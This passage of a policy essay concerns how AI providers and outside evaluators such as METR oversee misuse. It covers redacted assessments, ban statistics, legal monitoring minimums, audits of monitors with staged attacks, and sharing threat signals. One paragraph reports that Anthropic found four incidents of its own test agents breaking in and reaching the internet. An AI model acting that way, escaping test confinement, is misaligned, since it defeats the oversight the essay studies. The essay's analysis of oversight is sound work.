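Competition limits what the public can learn even when a company lets evaluators in, because the company can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

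METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and to describe them in general terms. It also published a disagreement with Anthropic on the same day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

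Outside scrutiny can also help before an evaluator reaches any conclusion. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic staff were assembling records for METR in August when they noticed a set of test transcripts that the company's July search for break-ins had missed. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

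All of this work concerned the company's own agents, tests and research, so it provides little evidence on whether EFS, PSP or Claude's nightly self-assessment catches a customer who is planning an attack.

### What the companies publish

Providers publish evidence about customers' misuse mainly in threat reports, which describe operations the provider has selected, and transparency reports, which give totals. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it has banned, how many people appealed and how many appeals succeeded, and OpenAI publishes counts of government data requests and reports of child sexual abuse material.

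Totals like these are hard to interpret. Suppose a provider bans 1 million accounts in six months, 50,000 of their owners appeal and 2,000 win. At least 2,000 bans were wrong. If people who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number would be

1,000,000 × (2,000 ÷ 50,000) = 40,000.

The real number could be lower, since spammers rarely appeal, or higher, since some innocent people give up. The totals also don't show how much misuse went undetected. If bans fall by half, the provider may have driven attackers away or its detector may have stopped working.

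Independent researchers cannot settle this. They can send prompts to a model and see which ones it blocks, but they cannot see which accounts the provider investigates afterwards. They have little access to business traffic, and for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), the provider may have no text to show them. Anthropic lists tests of its models by METR and by UK and US government institutes, but these tests cannot measure how well the company notices misuse among its customers.

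A provider could publish more, such as the results of staged attacks on each access route, without exposing anyone's conversations. Attackers would learn something from poor results on one route, so the provider might need to fix the problem before publishing.

### A common minimum

A government could require every provider of a sufficiently capable model to compare requests over a set period, regardless of who stores the records. This would answer the undercutting argument, because customers could not escape the monitoring by changing provider. A cautious company would also not have to choose between its safety policy and its largest customers.

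The main objection to a legal minimum is that nobody yet knows what it should be. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's policy into law in June 2026, it might have required providers to hold 30 days of text themselves. That would have made EFS and ZDR with PSP illegal, although they may detect attacks just as well and expose a smaller amount of confidential material.

A rule based on results would leave more room for new designs, though someone would have to test the monitors. It could require a monitor to catch a certain share of staged attacks within a certain time and let the provider and customer decide where to keep the text.

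A rule that sets minimum monitoring for hosted models would not cover a person who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer. As downloadable models improve, a strict minimum could push some attackers to switch to them, along with privacy-conscious customers who have done nothing wrong.

### Independent audits

Auditors could run those tests and check privacy claims, such as a claim that staff cannot read stored text. Amodei has proposed that every frontier developer give evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-like access, and has compared this to the way regulators place supervisors inside banks.

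Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors because supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors, if applied to METR, would probably force it to step aside.

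METR's willingness to publish its doubts counts against the strongest version of this criticism. The problem of authority remains, because an evaluator that can report a weakness but cannot make the company fix it depends on public pressure or the company's goodwill.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors have little to verify because companies do not yet make standard, precise claims about the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence first.

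That difficulty is smaller for monitoring customers' traffic. "Our staff cannot open this file" and "the monitor catches 80% of attacks spread over 30 days" are both precise claims, but testing the second properly would take some effort. If an auditor staged 50 attacks and the monitor caught 45, the measured rate would be 90%, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 78% to 97%, so even that result would not quite establish the 80% claim.

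An auditor is also another target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. If an auditor tested monitors with staged attacks, it would not need customers' conversations, so a worse breach would do less damage.

### Sharing signals between companies

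A shared warning system would help providers detect attackers who spread an operation over several of them. Companies could exchange network addresses, as well as hashes of payment cards or of prompts that keep appearing in fake accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

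Sharing has a serious cost when the first company is wrong. Suppose four providers each wrongly ban 1% of legitimate security firms in a year, and their mistakes are independent. A given firm's chance of losing access to at least one provider is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%,

while its chance of losing all four is 1 in 100 million. If every provider automatically copies the others' bans, the chance of losing all four also becomes 3.9%. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because the same harmless work looks suspicious to everyone, but automatic copying would still turn many local mistakes into industry-wide ones.

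Competition law is another concern, because rivals that agree on whom to refuse can be accused of organising a boycott, especially if the person they refuse is building a competing product. Each company would be safer deciding for itself from its own evidence.

The privacy systems of 2026 also leave providers less to share. The short signal OpenAI receives under PSP would not help Google recognise the attacker, and under EFS the report goes to the customer. A bank that found a thief using its key could pass on the thief's network address through the channels banks already use to warn one another about cyberattacks, but a dishonest customer would share nothing.

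A company that receives a warning could treat it only as a reason to search its own records. If it found no other sign of misuse, it would leave the account alone and delete the warning after a fixed time. The search would delay the response to a real attacker, but a security firm that one provider had misjudged could keep working with the other three.
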